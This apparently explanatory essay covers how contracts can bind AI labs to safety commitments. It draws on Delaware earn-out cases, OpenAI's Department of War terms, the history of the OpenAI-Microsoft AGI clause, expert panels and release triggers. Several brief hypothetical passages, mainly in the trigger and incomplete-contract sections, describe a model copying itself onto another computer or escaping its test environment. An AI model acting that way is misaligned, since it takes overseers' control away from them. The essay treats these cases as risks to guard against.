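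Delaware law does protect an approval process against deception. In *Dieckman v. Regency* (2017), an energy partnership's agreement shielded a merger from legal challenge if an independent committee or the outside investors approved it. The general partner obtained both approvals, but an investor alleged that one committee member had sat on an affiliated company's board until days before he joined the committee, and that the partnership had misled the outside investors about this. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because a party that relies on such a shield implicitly agrees not to obtain the approval by deception. If a contract treats a release as compliant once an outside reviewer approves it, a lab that gave the reviewer false test results would face the same argument.

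Bad faith remains the best ground for a claim. Potter Anderson's *Recent Earnout Decisions by Delaware Courts Provide Implied Covenant Lessons* describes two cases in which implied covenant claims survived pre-trial motions. In both, there were signs that the buyer had harmed its own business to avoid paying the sellers, by not collecting customers' payments or by reducing revenue.

### Two efforts clauses that went to trial

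Plaintiffs have had more success in court with express efforts clauses than with the implied covenant, at least in two large Delaware cases about earn-outs. In an earn-out, the buyer of a company pays part of the price later, if the business reaches agreed milestones. The buyer controls the work that determines whether it owes the rest, much as a lab controls the testing that determines whether it may release a model.

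Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion at once and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more for reaching ten milestones. Eight of these required 510(k) clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is for devices similar to one already on the market. J&J promised commercially reasonable efforts to reach them. The contract defined those efforts by J&J's usual practice for its own "priority medical device products" of similar potential. J&J could take ten factors into account, including safety, competition and expected profit. It could not act in order to avoid a milestone payment, or let the cost of the payments influence its decisions.

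Within days of the closing, J&J had iPlatform, Auris's main robot, compete against Verb, a robot J&J had been developing in a joint venture. Over 25 days, eight surgeons tried seven difficult procedures on both machines. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to prepare. iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the team, although it had forecast a year's delay in its own documents. J&J's chief executive asked why the combined robot had a lower valuation than the two separate ones. The finance chief replied that the comparison improved once he considered what would happen to the contingent payments, meaning that J&J would not have to make them.

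The courts rejected J&J's argument that the ten factors preserved its right to make business decisions like these. The factors let J&J choose among reasonable ways to reach the milestones, but not sacrifice the milestones to other goals. J&J had not put its own priority robot, Velys, through anything similar, so it had not given iPlatform the efforts it owed.

The clause did leave J&J real discretion. J&J spent months trying to persuade the FDA that no new clinical trial was needed for a milestone involving Monarch, Auris's lung robot. It failed and missed the deadline. The trial judge found the efforts flawed but commercially reasonable, because J&J had been trying to reach the milestone.

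The trial court awarded the sellers more than $1 billion in September 2024, including $900 million for breach of contract. The judge calculated the contract damages by multiplying each missed payment by the milestone's chance of success, which gave $300 million for the first iPlatform milestone (75% of $400 million) and $600 million for five others (80% of $750 million). In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court removed the $300 million and upheld the $600 million. It also upheld about $61 million for fraud, because J&J's chief executive had presented a Monarch milestone as nearly certain without mentioning a patient's death and an FDA investigation. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers.

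The $300 million had depended on the implied covenant. After the deal closed, the FDA decided that new robots like iPlatform needed a different review, called De Novo. The trial judge found that this made little difference to iPlatform's timetable and held that J&J had an implied duty to seek De Novo approval instead. The Supreme Court reversed that holding because the contract named only 510(k) clearance, De Novo review already existed at signing, and the FDA had been signaling a change. The sellers could have asked for the words "or any successor or alternative pathway".

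An AI contract that names a particular government test carries the same risk, since governments revise their tests. The Auris contract also listed things the buyer could not consider, and that list is worth copying. A safety clause could bar a lab from considering a rival's release date when it decides whether a model is ready. The lab would still judge its own model, but its internal emails could then prove a breach, as J&J's did.

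The second case involved an outward-facing clause, which measured the buyer's efforts by what a similarly situated company would do. Alexion, a drug company, bought Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million up front and up to $800 million more for eight milestones in developing an antibody drug. Alexion had to use commercially reasonable efforts for seven years, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2024).

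The program had a lot of bad luck. Most of the drug supply was contaminated, and the pandemic stopped the trials. Then AstraZeneca bought Alexion in July 2021, after promising its own investors $500 million a year in savings, and Alexion put every program under review. A monkey died in a safety study, but further investigation cleared the drug, and an outside consultant found enough evidence to resume the human trial. Alexion still cut its estimates of the drug's chances of success in two diseases from 30% and 34% to 10% each (Goodwin, 2025) and ended the program that December.

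Vice Chancellor Zurn found that Alexion had breached the efforts clause. Alexion said it decided mainly because of the trial data, but she concluded that AstraZeneca's savings target had influenced the decision. An outward-facing standard is useful against such reasons because a typical company in Alexion's position would not have had that target to meet. She awarded $130 million for the first milestone, which Alexion had reached but not paid for. In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2025), she added about $181 million for the breach. Alexion won about $12 million on a counterclaim over the drug supply. She ruled on interest on August 3, 2026, in *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026). The parties were still settling the final order then, so no appeal court had yet reviewed the result.

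In May 2026, another Delaware judge dismissed before trial most of the sellers' claims that the buyer, the medical device company Zimmer Biomet, had failed to make commercially reasonable efforts, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Largely Dismisses Post-Merger Earnout Claims* (2026).

Both benchmarks are hard to apply to AI. Drug development has many companies, standard trial phases and public databases of success rates, and the Alexion judge used all of these. Only a handful of labs train the most capable models, and much of their testing is private. If competition led them all to shorten their tests, an outward-facing standard would weaken too. An inward-facing standard would weaken as soon as the lab bound by it shortened its own tests. A contract could prevent this by setting a minimum, such as a number of weeks or a named list of tests, and using the benchmark only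 to decide how much testing is required beyond that minimum.

Litigation is also slow. The Auris sellers sued in October 2020 and got their final judgment in January 2026. That delay is tolerable when the dispute is about money, but a lab's model could be several generations out of date before a court decided whether the lab had tested it properly.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

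On February 28, 2026, OpenAI published part of a new contract with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, for the use of OpenAI's models on classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the contract's wording on permitted uses, and a March 2 update quotes some additional terms. OpenAI chose which passages to publish. The contract is with a customer rather than an investor, but an investor's license could contain the same kind of restriction.

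OpenAI describes three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract's wording is narrower because most of its limits depend on other rules.

| Subject | Published term | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| General use | The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | The law |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | The law and the Department's own policy |
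| Other high-stakes decisions | The system will not take over decisions that need human approval under the same authorities | The law and the Department's own policy |
| Weapons testing | Uses of AI in autonomous systems must go through testing under a directive of January 25, 2023 | A dated Department directive |
| Private information | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons, as consistent with listed authorities | The Constitution, statutes, an executive order and directives |
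| Domestic law enforcement | None, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit | Statutes |
| Domestic surveillance (added in March) | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with commercially acquired personal data | Partly the contract itself |

The term on autonomous weapons forbids the system to direct them only where a law, a regulation or the Department itself requires human control. If no law or regulation required it, the Department could end the prohibition by dropping its own requirement, without breaching the contract or asking OpenAI for permission.

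OpenAI denies that this could happen. It says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its systems must meet those standards even if the government later changes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote on X that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), writing for the AI research company Answer.AI in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published text does not freeze the law. They say that "lawful" ordinarily means lawful when someone acts. Parties who want to fix the law as of a given date use a "freezing clause", which the published text lacks. They cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which savings banks had contracts requiring them to comply with applicable statutes and regulations, and Congress then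 changed the rules. On their account, the Supreme Court read this wording as a duty to obey the law as it changed.

Some of their other precedents are less relevant. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a contract that promised free railroad passes because Congress had since banned them. There, a later law forbade what the contract required, whereas the worry about the Department is that later rules will permit more than today's do. A supplier can forbid a use that the law allows, and *Mottley* doesn't prevent a government department from agreeing to that. Even *Winstar* leaves room for such a promise, since the government could still owe damages for the change. OpenAI's position is weak mostly because of its wording, and different wording might have fixed it.

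OpenAI's best argument is that the contract cites the weapons directive by date, because a drafter who wanted the current version of a policy would normally leave the date out. Howard and Versweyveld answer that the sentence describes the directive and creates no duty. A court might disagree, since courts try to give every term some effect. But the dated sentence is about testing. The human control requirement comes from the sentence before it, which refers to "Department policy" without a date. So even if OpenAI is right about the directive, the contract fixes only the testing standard, and the Department can still relax its policy on human control.

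Mulligan's statement doesn't help much because she made it after the deal, and what one side privately meant by a phrase carries little weight unless the other side knew of it and agreed. Howard and Versweyveld also quote Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, as saying that the Department can change its own policies "whenever it wants".

The March addition is stronger. It prohibits the intentional surveillance of US persons and states that the Department understands this to include tracking them with commercially acquired personal data. Government agencies have bought such data without warrants and defended the practice as legal, so this term seems to forbid something that a bare reference to the law might allow. But the prohibition opens with a reference to applicable laws, so a government lawyer could argue that it covers only unlawful surveillance. It also covers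 only deliberate acts, and the Department would initially judge its own intentions. OpenAI adds that the Department has confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement, a limit that is easier to check than intent.

OpenAI relies on more than the wording. It says that it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack" (the filters and monitoring software around the model), that the models run only in the cloud, and that its own security-cleared staff are involved. If this is accurate, OpenAI can block a use without first proving a breach, which may well restrain the Department more than the disputed phrases do. However, nothing in the published text obliges OpenAI to keep any particular filter if the Department presses for its removal.

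### Promises to follow the lab's own safety policy

An investor might try to avoid vague standards by having the lab promise to follow its published safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both policies describe tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will use if a model has them. They are much more specific than "appropriate safeguards", but each company can rewrite its own.

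Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust does not have to consent, and investors have no role. That version also narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

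OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to weaken its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. An investor that cares about safety would probably most want the policy to hold in this situation.

Both companies revise these documents often, so the amendment terms that matter to an investor are those in force when it signs. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days, with a justification, but it doesn't prevent them from weakening the framework.

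The effect of a clause that refers to such a policy depends on its wording. If the lab promises to follow its policy "as amended from time to time", it can lower the standard and then comply with it. The promise still has some value, because the lab must follow the current text until it completes the amendment, and a board vote and public notice take some time. A lab that skipped a required test on Monday and changed the policy on Friday would still have breached the clause.

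If the contract instead attaches the policy as it stood on a given date, the lab can't escape its commitments by rewriting the policy. But AI tests go out of date quickly, and the lab might have to keep running an obsolete evaluation even when a better one exists. A common compromise would be to allow changes that make the policy no less protective. Someone then has to decide whether a new version meets that standard, and if the contract leaves that to the lab, the investor again relies on the lab's judgment. The investor could ask for a right to approve changes, or for a named outside reviewer to compare the two versions.

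Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI may have a similar problem. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI has been declared, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement doesn't define the phrase or identify who decides what is appropriate. The contract may do both, but it is not public.

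The balance of power between the companies depends partly on who decides whether the guardrails are adequate. If OpenAI decides, it could delay handing over a very capable model until Microsoft accepted strict conditions. If Microsoft decides, it would be judging its own safeguards for some of the most powerful systems in the world. If the contract names nobody, a court might find the guardrail requirement too vague to enforce. According to Microsoft's summary of the April 2026 amended agreement, its license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The summary doesn't mention guardrails, but it could leave out terms that remain in force, so the omission doesn't establish that the companies dropped them.

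## When a clause depends on a future event such as AGI

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. An event that makes a clause take effect is called a trigger. Triggers suit safety clauses because the worst dangers of AI may come from systems that don't exist yet, so the parties can't say when those dangers will arise. A workable trigger needs a defined event, a person who declares it, evidence that an outsider can check, and a stated consequence. If any of these is missing, the parties will probably discover the gap when one of them stands to lose a lot of money.

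Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pay investors to take on the risk of a rare disaster. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what one bond covered. The industry has since moved toward triggers such as wind speed at a specified place. Earn-outs in biotech deals similarly depend on whether the FDA has approved a drug by a certain date.

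Wind speed and FDA approval are verifiable, meaning a party can prove them to a court or another outside judge. But a slow storm can flood a city without reaching the wind speed that triggers a catastrophe bond. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk, and safety clauses have it too, because the events easiest to prove are often poor measures of danger.

### The license that stopped at AGI

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), collects this and later official statements about the clause. The 2019 contract, now a trial exhibit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according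 to techyes.

This definition nearly copies OpenAI's 2018 charter, except that the charter refers to "systems" rather than a single system. If ten specialized systems had together outperformed people at most work, but no single one had, OpenAI could have reached AGI under its charter but not under its contract.

The limit protected OpenAI's control over its most powerful technology. Without it, Microsoft might have claimed commercial rights to the systems that OpenAI had promised to use for everyone's benefit. But the limit did not require OpenAI to be careful with AGI. Under the known terms, OpenAI could have kept AGI from Microsoft and then released it untested.

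In 2019 OpenAI may have had better protection than the AGI limit. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". If the contract matched his description, OpenAI could withhold any model it thought dangerous without anyone having to decide whether it was AGI. That option seems to have shrunk or disappeared. Elon Musk's 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reproduced, alleged that Microsoft's license covered all of OpenAI's pre-AGI technologies and that OpenAI's board determined when the company had attained AGI. A complaint is only one side's account, but Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had attained AGI.

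OpenAI and Microsoft had opposing interests in whether AGI was declared, because a declaration would have given OpenAI a way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at trial in 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he had wanted to secure Microsoft's access to the technology, according to GeekWire.

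A court would have had trouble checking a declaration against the definition. Reuters points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that a system may be impossible to measure before anyone uses it in the real world. It is also unclear whether "most" refers to workers or wages. If a system outperformed people at every job done on a computer, and those jobs made up 40% of employment but 60% of wages, it would count as AGI only if "most" referred to wages.

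If the contract let OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had been reached, a court might have asked only whether the board had decided honestly. Microsoft would have had the money and the motive to contest a dishonest declaration. But if the board dishonestly failed to declare AGI, neither company was likely to sue, because Microsoft gained from the silence and OpenAI would have been suing itself. Musk tried to raise the issue as an outsider, in a complaint suggesting that Q*, an OpenAI project, might be AGI and alleging that the board had made no such finding.

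Musk's dispute with OpenAI went to a jury in 2026 over whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. According to The Information, the judge told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. The trial therefore didn't test whether any OpenAI system met the definition of AGI.

The board was also less independent of Microsoft than the clause required. After it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Altman and others at OpenAI consulted Nadella about possible new directors, and he objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, therefore had a say in who might make one. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored him, and nobody is known to have mentioned AGI in those messages.

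### A profit test for AGI

The next version of the clause is known only from press reports. In December 2024 The Information, quoted by Willison, reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the documents, a 2023 agreement said OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which was about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

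This version mainly protected Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so it could not plausibly declare AGI for years. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, declaring AGI before 2030 would have done little to keep the technology from Microsoft, which the limit was originally meant to do.

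Profit is much easier to measure than performance at "most economically valuable work", because companies keep audited accounts. But the reported test was the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profit, which requires a forecast. Suppose OpenAI had earned $10 billion from a new system in its first year and declared AGI based on a ten-year projection. Microsoft could have replied that rivals would cut prices within two years, and a court would have had to choose between the two forecasts. A test based on profits already earned would have avoided this dispute, but the clause would have been triggered later.

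Neither form of the test measured danger. A company could earn $100 billion from a harmless chatbot with advertising, while an unreleased model that can hack into power stations earns nothing. The test could even discourage caution. If OpenAI had held back a profitable model because it was dangerous, it would have had less revenue to show that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have kept its rights for longer.

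### The expert panel and the end of the clause

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The contract is unpublished. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for the restructuring it completed that day, GeekWire reported. Microsoft was therefore in a strong position to ask for the verification requirement.

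The panel addressed Microsoft's fear that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, but not the possibility that OpenAI would reach AGI and not declare it. The terms OpenAI published say that the process starts when OpenAI declares AGI, and they don't mention any way for Microsoft, a regulator or the panel itself to start it.

The announcement also doesn't specify what counts as a declaration. According to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that the world had barely noticed. This evidently wasn't a declaration under the contract, because the companies said in February that their revenue share was unchanged. A contract can prevent arguments over such remarks by requiring a signed notice to a named person.

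OpenAI had strong financial reasons to give such a notice. It reportedly paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and those payments would have ended once the panel verified AGI. The Information reported, according to Reuters, that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. The blacked-out definitions in Amazon's letter might confirm this. If the report is right, declaring AGI could also have brought OpenAI money from Amazon.

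By this point the clause had lost most of its original purpose. Microsoft would keep its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified AGI. Verification would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but it is unclear what that category covers. Under the announcement, it includes models meant only for internal use but excludes model weights, the numbers that make up a model.

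The IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law, objected that the companies had tied legal rights to an event that a private mechanism would determine "with no public accountability". The objection seems right, because neither company has published the panel's membership or instructions, so an outsider could not have known whether the experts were independent or what they would measure.

On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon and others, it and Microsoft issued a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). Neither this statement nor the October announcement included the definition, so outside readers could not tell whether it was the 2019 wording, the reported profit test, or something else.

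Exactly two months later, the companies announced another amendment. The table compares the terms in the two official announcements.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI can serve its products on any cloud |
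| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Apply before anyone declares AGI | Not mentioned |

Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead "as far as I can tell", and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, also read the new wording as ending it. They are almost certainly right about payments and exclusivity. Microsoft's access to research methods may still depend on the panel, because the announcement doesn't mention that access.

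Both companies gained commercially. Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and in exchange it gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI, but it obtained a cap on them. The official announcement confirms the cap but gives no figure. Outlook Business reported that The Information put it at $38 billion, citing one person familiar with the arrangement.

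If OpenAI does pay 20% of qualifying revenue, it would reach a $38 billion cap after about $190 billion of that revenue. The parties might still dispute which sales qualify, but an accountant could resolve most of those disputes. The companies therefore now use a date and a sum of money instead of an event that nobody could define. The new terms are far easier to enforce, but a model becoming more capable or more dangerous does not trigger any of them.

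### What an expert panel can decide

The October announcement doesn't specify how the panel would have decided, or which state's law would have applied. Delaware law is a useful guide because Delaware courts have often decided how much power a contract gives to an outside expert.

Delaware law distinguishes arbitration from expert determination. Arbitrators can generally decide all the legal and factual issues needed to resolve a dispute, according to Troutman Pepper's *Expert Determination or Arbitration?* (2024), and courts can set aside their decisions only on narrow grounds. An expert usually decides one factual dispute within the expert's field, as Duane Morris explains. The court normally still decides what the contract means.

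In *Penton v. Informa* (2018), a merger agreement sent certain disputes to an accountant. A Delaware judge held that this was an expert determination. The parties could have authorized the accountant to interpret the agreement but had not, so the court had to interpret it and decide what the accountant could consider. It concluded that the agreement barred the accountant from considering extrinsic evidence (evidence from outside the document, such as earlier drafts).

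The label in a contract doesn't determine whether a decision-maker is an arbitrator or an expert. The contract in *ArchKey v. Mona* (2023) called an accountant an "arbitrator", but the court found that he was an expert, partly because the contract specified no arbitration organization or rules, according to Mondaq. In *Kevin Sapp v. Industrial Action Services LLC*, a federal appeal, the contract used neither label and gave an accounting firm 30 days to audit two types of financial statement. Judge Ambro ruled that the parties had not agreed to arbitrate. A more recent Delaware decision on an earn-out likewise let an accountant resolve accounting questions but not legal ones, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Decision Drawing Line Between Expert and Arbitrator*.

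This division of labor works well enough for accounts, because accountants share standards for most of the terms they apply. It would work badly for AGI. Computer scientists could test whether a system writes better software than professional programmers. But whether "economically valuable work" includes plumbing or unpaid childcare depends on what OpenAI and Microsoft agreed, and the answer could determine the outcome before anyone ran a test.

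A panel of experts could still decide some such questions. In a dispute over the value of a departed co-founder's stake, the Delaware court held that an appraiser may interpret contract terms "to the extent necessary to fulfill its valuation task" but may not address broader questions of interpretation, according to another report by Mondaq. An AGI panel would have to interpret almost every word of the definition to do its job. The losing company could therefore argue that the panel had decided a legal question that belonged to the court, and the winner would reply that the panel's task required it to interpret the definition.

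The co-founder went to court after two appraisers had reported but before anyone had chosen the third. OpenAI or Microsoft could similarly have challenged the panel's instructions midway or contested the appointments. Few people are qualified to judge the most capable AI systems, and many of them have worked for OpenAI, Microsoft or a competitor, or own shares in one. Nadella's public standard for success was growth of 10% a year in the world economy, so he and Altman would probably have nominated very different experts.

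The panel's finding would have been final only to the extent that the contract made it so. Contracts often make an expert's determination binding "except in the case of manifest error", meaning an obvious mistake. If the loser refuses to comply, the winner has to sue for breach of contract and ask the court to apply the finding.

Parties who want a panel to settle everything can choose arbitration or expressly give their experts the power to interpret the contract. The losing party then has little chance of reversing a bad decision. Parties who prefer a narrow expert determination should define the main terms in the contract, for example by listing the occupations that count and stating whether the experts will measure wages or the number of workers. They also need someone to appoint the experts if one side refuses to, and a rule for what happens if the experts miss their deadline.

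### Other events a clause could use

A safety clause can depend on events other than AGI. If an investor wants an outside review before a lab releases a particularly capable model, the contract could require the review once the model reaches a certain benchmark score, is found to have a dangerous ability, or has had a certain amount of training. An accident or a regulator's decision could also trigger the review.

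A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Its score is easy to check, at least if someone other than the lab runs the test. But the lab can avoid the trigger by testing a weaker version of the model or by not running the test. If a high score brings a reward, the lab can train the model on similar questions.

Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. When Epoch AI, a research organization, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A clause written at the launch might have required a review when a model reached 50%, which would have looked remote, but OpenAI would have passed that score within 14 months. Once the tier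 was saturated, it could no longer be used to measure how much more capable the next model was. Skill at hard mathematics is also only loosely related to the harm a model could do.

A capability threshold describes the dangerous ability directly. For example, a clause might apply once a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies use thresholds of this kind. Such thresholds are closer to what the investor cares about, but it is harder to prove that a model has crossed one. A lab that wants to stay below the threshold can test the model briefly, without the tools a real user would have, and truthfully report that it found nothing. The contract can reduce this problem by naming an outside tester and setting a minimum level of effort and access for the tests. The meaning of "substantial help" also changes as other sources of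 help improve, so the parties should state what the novice is assumed to have, such as a search engine.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is probably the easiest trigger to apply in advance. A lab knows roughly how many chips it will run and for how long, and its cloud provider has records too. The October 2025 agreement set compute limits that applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. The companies did not publish the limits but described them as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

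A lab could stay under a compute limit by dividing the work into several training runs and counting only the last. California's SB 53 deals with this by counting later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, and a contract could copy that rule. Progress in training methods is harder to allow for, because as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, a limit that covered the most dangerous models in 2025 will miss some of them later.

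Accidents provide evidence of actual harm, but a clause triggered by one takes effect too late to prevent it. The clause also gives the lab a reason to avoid looking for incidents or to describe them as ordinary software faults. Following the catastrophe bond industry's solution, the clause could rely on a record that the lab doesn't control, such as a hospital's report or a police investigation. A definition of an accident that covers only deaths and losses over $100 million would be too narrow. It would exclude a model that escapes from its test environment without doing damage, which might be the most useful warning the investor could get.

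A regulator's finding is easy to prove and comes from someone outside the deal. But a clause that depends on one can't take effect unless an agency has the authority, staff and willingness to make the finding. Labs can lobby against a finding, or release a model first in a country where the agency has no power. Regulators also change their procedures, as the FDA did in the Auris case. A clause can be worded to cover successor procedures, but that doesn't help if the government abolishes the review.

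Compute and capability triggers have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. A compute threshold could determine which models need testing, and a capability test could determine whether the lab may release them. The lab would know before training began that it had to test the model, and a low benchmark score wouldn't remove that duty.

The contract should also specify what happens if nobody makes a decision. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept its rights as long as OpenAI did not declare AGI. A safety clause can set the opposite default by prohibiting release until the outside tester has certified that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the lab delays appointing the tester or withholds access to the model, it delays its own release.

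## Who should decide what the contract cannot foresee

Suppose an investment contract prohibits a lab from releasing a model until an outside tester certifies that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The tester certifies a new model, but mentions that the model copied itself onto another computer during the tests. The contract has no term on self-copying, so the lab can release the model. The lab owns it, and nobody else has a right to stop the release.

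Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what must happen in every situation that may arise. Long-term contracts are nearly always incomplete. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of a 1980 deal between a computer maker and a software company, which could hardly have covered the rise of the internet. Oliver Hart won a Nobel prize in 2016 for work on who should make the decisions that a contract leaves open.

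### Ownership and the power to decide

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, describe a publisher that hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The publisher then finds that another print run would be profitable, but the contract does not provide for one. The printer decides whether to do it, because the printer owns the press. Grossman and Hart call this right to decide a residual right of control. It covers every use of an asset that the owner has not signed away or lost to the government.

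In their analysis, two managers sign a contract, and each then puts effort, which no contract could specify, into the relationship. Later, when both can see which decisions matter, they renegotiate. Bargaining costs nothing and both have the same information, so they always reach the decision with the largest combined gain. But an owner can refuse to cooperate and so gets a larger share of that gain. A manager who expects a small share puts in less effort at the start. Giving ownership to one side therefore encourages that side's effort and discourages the other's.

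*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates the problem with a power plant next to a coal mine, whose contract doesn't specify how much ash the coal may contain. Ten years later, the mine's owner can demand a high price for cleaner coal by threatening to supply high-ash coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be too expensive for the plant. Economists call this hold-up. A cloud company that designs its data centers around one lab is in a similar position, which gives it a reason to ask for control rights unrelated to safety.

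*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership of an asset as the power to exclude others from it. In its example, a chef on a yacht could spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 three ways with the skipper and the customer. His share would be 80, so he doesn't learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can do without this skipper and splits the 240 only with the customer. He gets 120, so he learns. The owner of a lab's models and computers has the same influence over researchers who need them to do their work.

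Hart and Moore also point out that an investor can buy a share of a firm's profits by contract without acquiring any control over its assets. In principle, a lab can therefore give its investors most of the profits and give someone else the power to decide on releases. Hart warns that buying a coal mine achieves little if only its present manager can run it, because she can still demand a huge raise for supplying a different kind of coal. A safety board that controls a lab's models has the same problem if the researchers can leave together, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023.

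### Control that moves with events

Aghion and Bolton (1992) consider an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about private benefits, such as the satisfaction of pursuing a vision. A safety mission is a private benefit in this sense, since the founders value it but the investor can't receive it as money.

Hart illustrates the conflict with an entrepreneur who owns 10% of a project and gets $100 worth of satisfaction from continuing it. If closing the project would save $200, closing is better for the entrepreneur and investor together, but the entrepreneur would continue because their share of the savings is only $20. If closing would save only $80, continuing is better for the two together, but the investor would close the project.

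Neither the investor nor the entrepreneur should always be in charge. Aghion and Bolton propose that control depend on events that the parties can verify. The investor decides when money matters most, and the entrepreneur decides when private benefits do. The boundary is set so that the investor expects to recover its investment. A published comment on their paper, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that this result holds only under an additional condition.

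The investor and the entrepreneur could also bargain to avoid a bad decision. When closing saves $200, the investor could pay the entrepreneur between $80 and $180 to agree to it. When closing saves $80 and the investor is in charge, the entrepreneur would have to offer at least $72 to keep the project going, but an entrepreneur who needed an investor might not have that much. A nonprofit or trust that wants a lab to slow down usually can't afford to pay for a delay either, so it needs the right to order one.

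### Whether a cleverer contract would do

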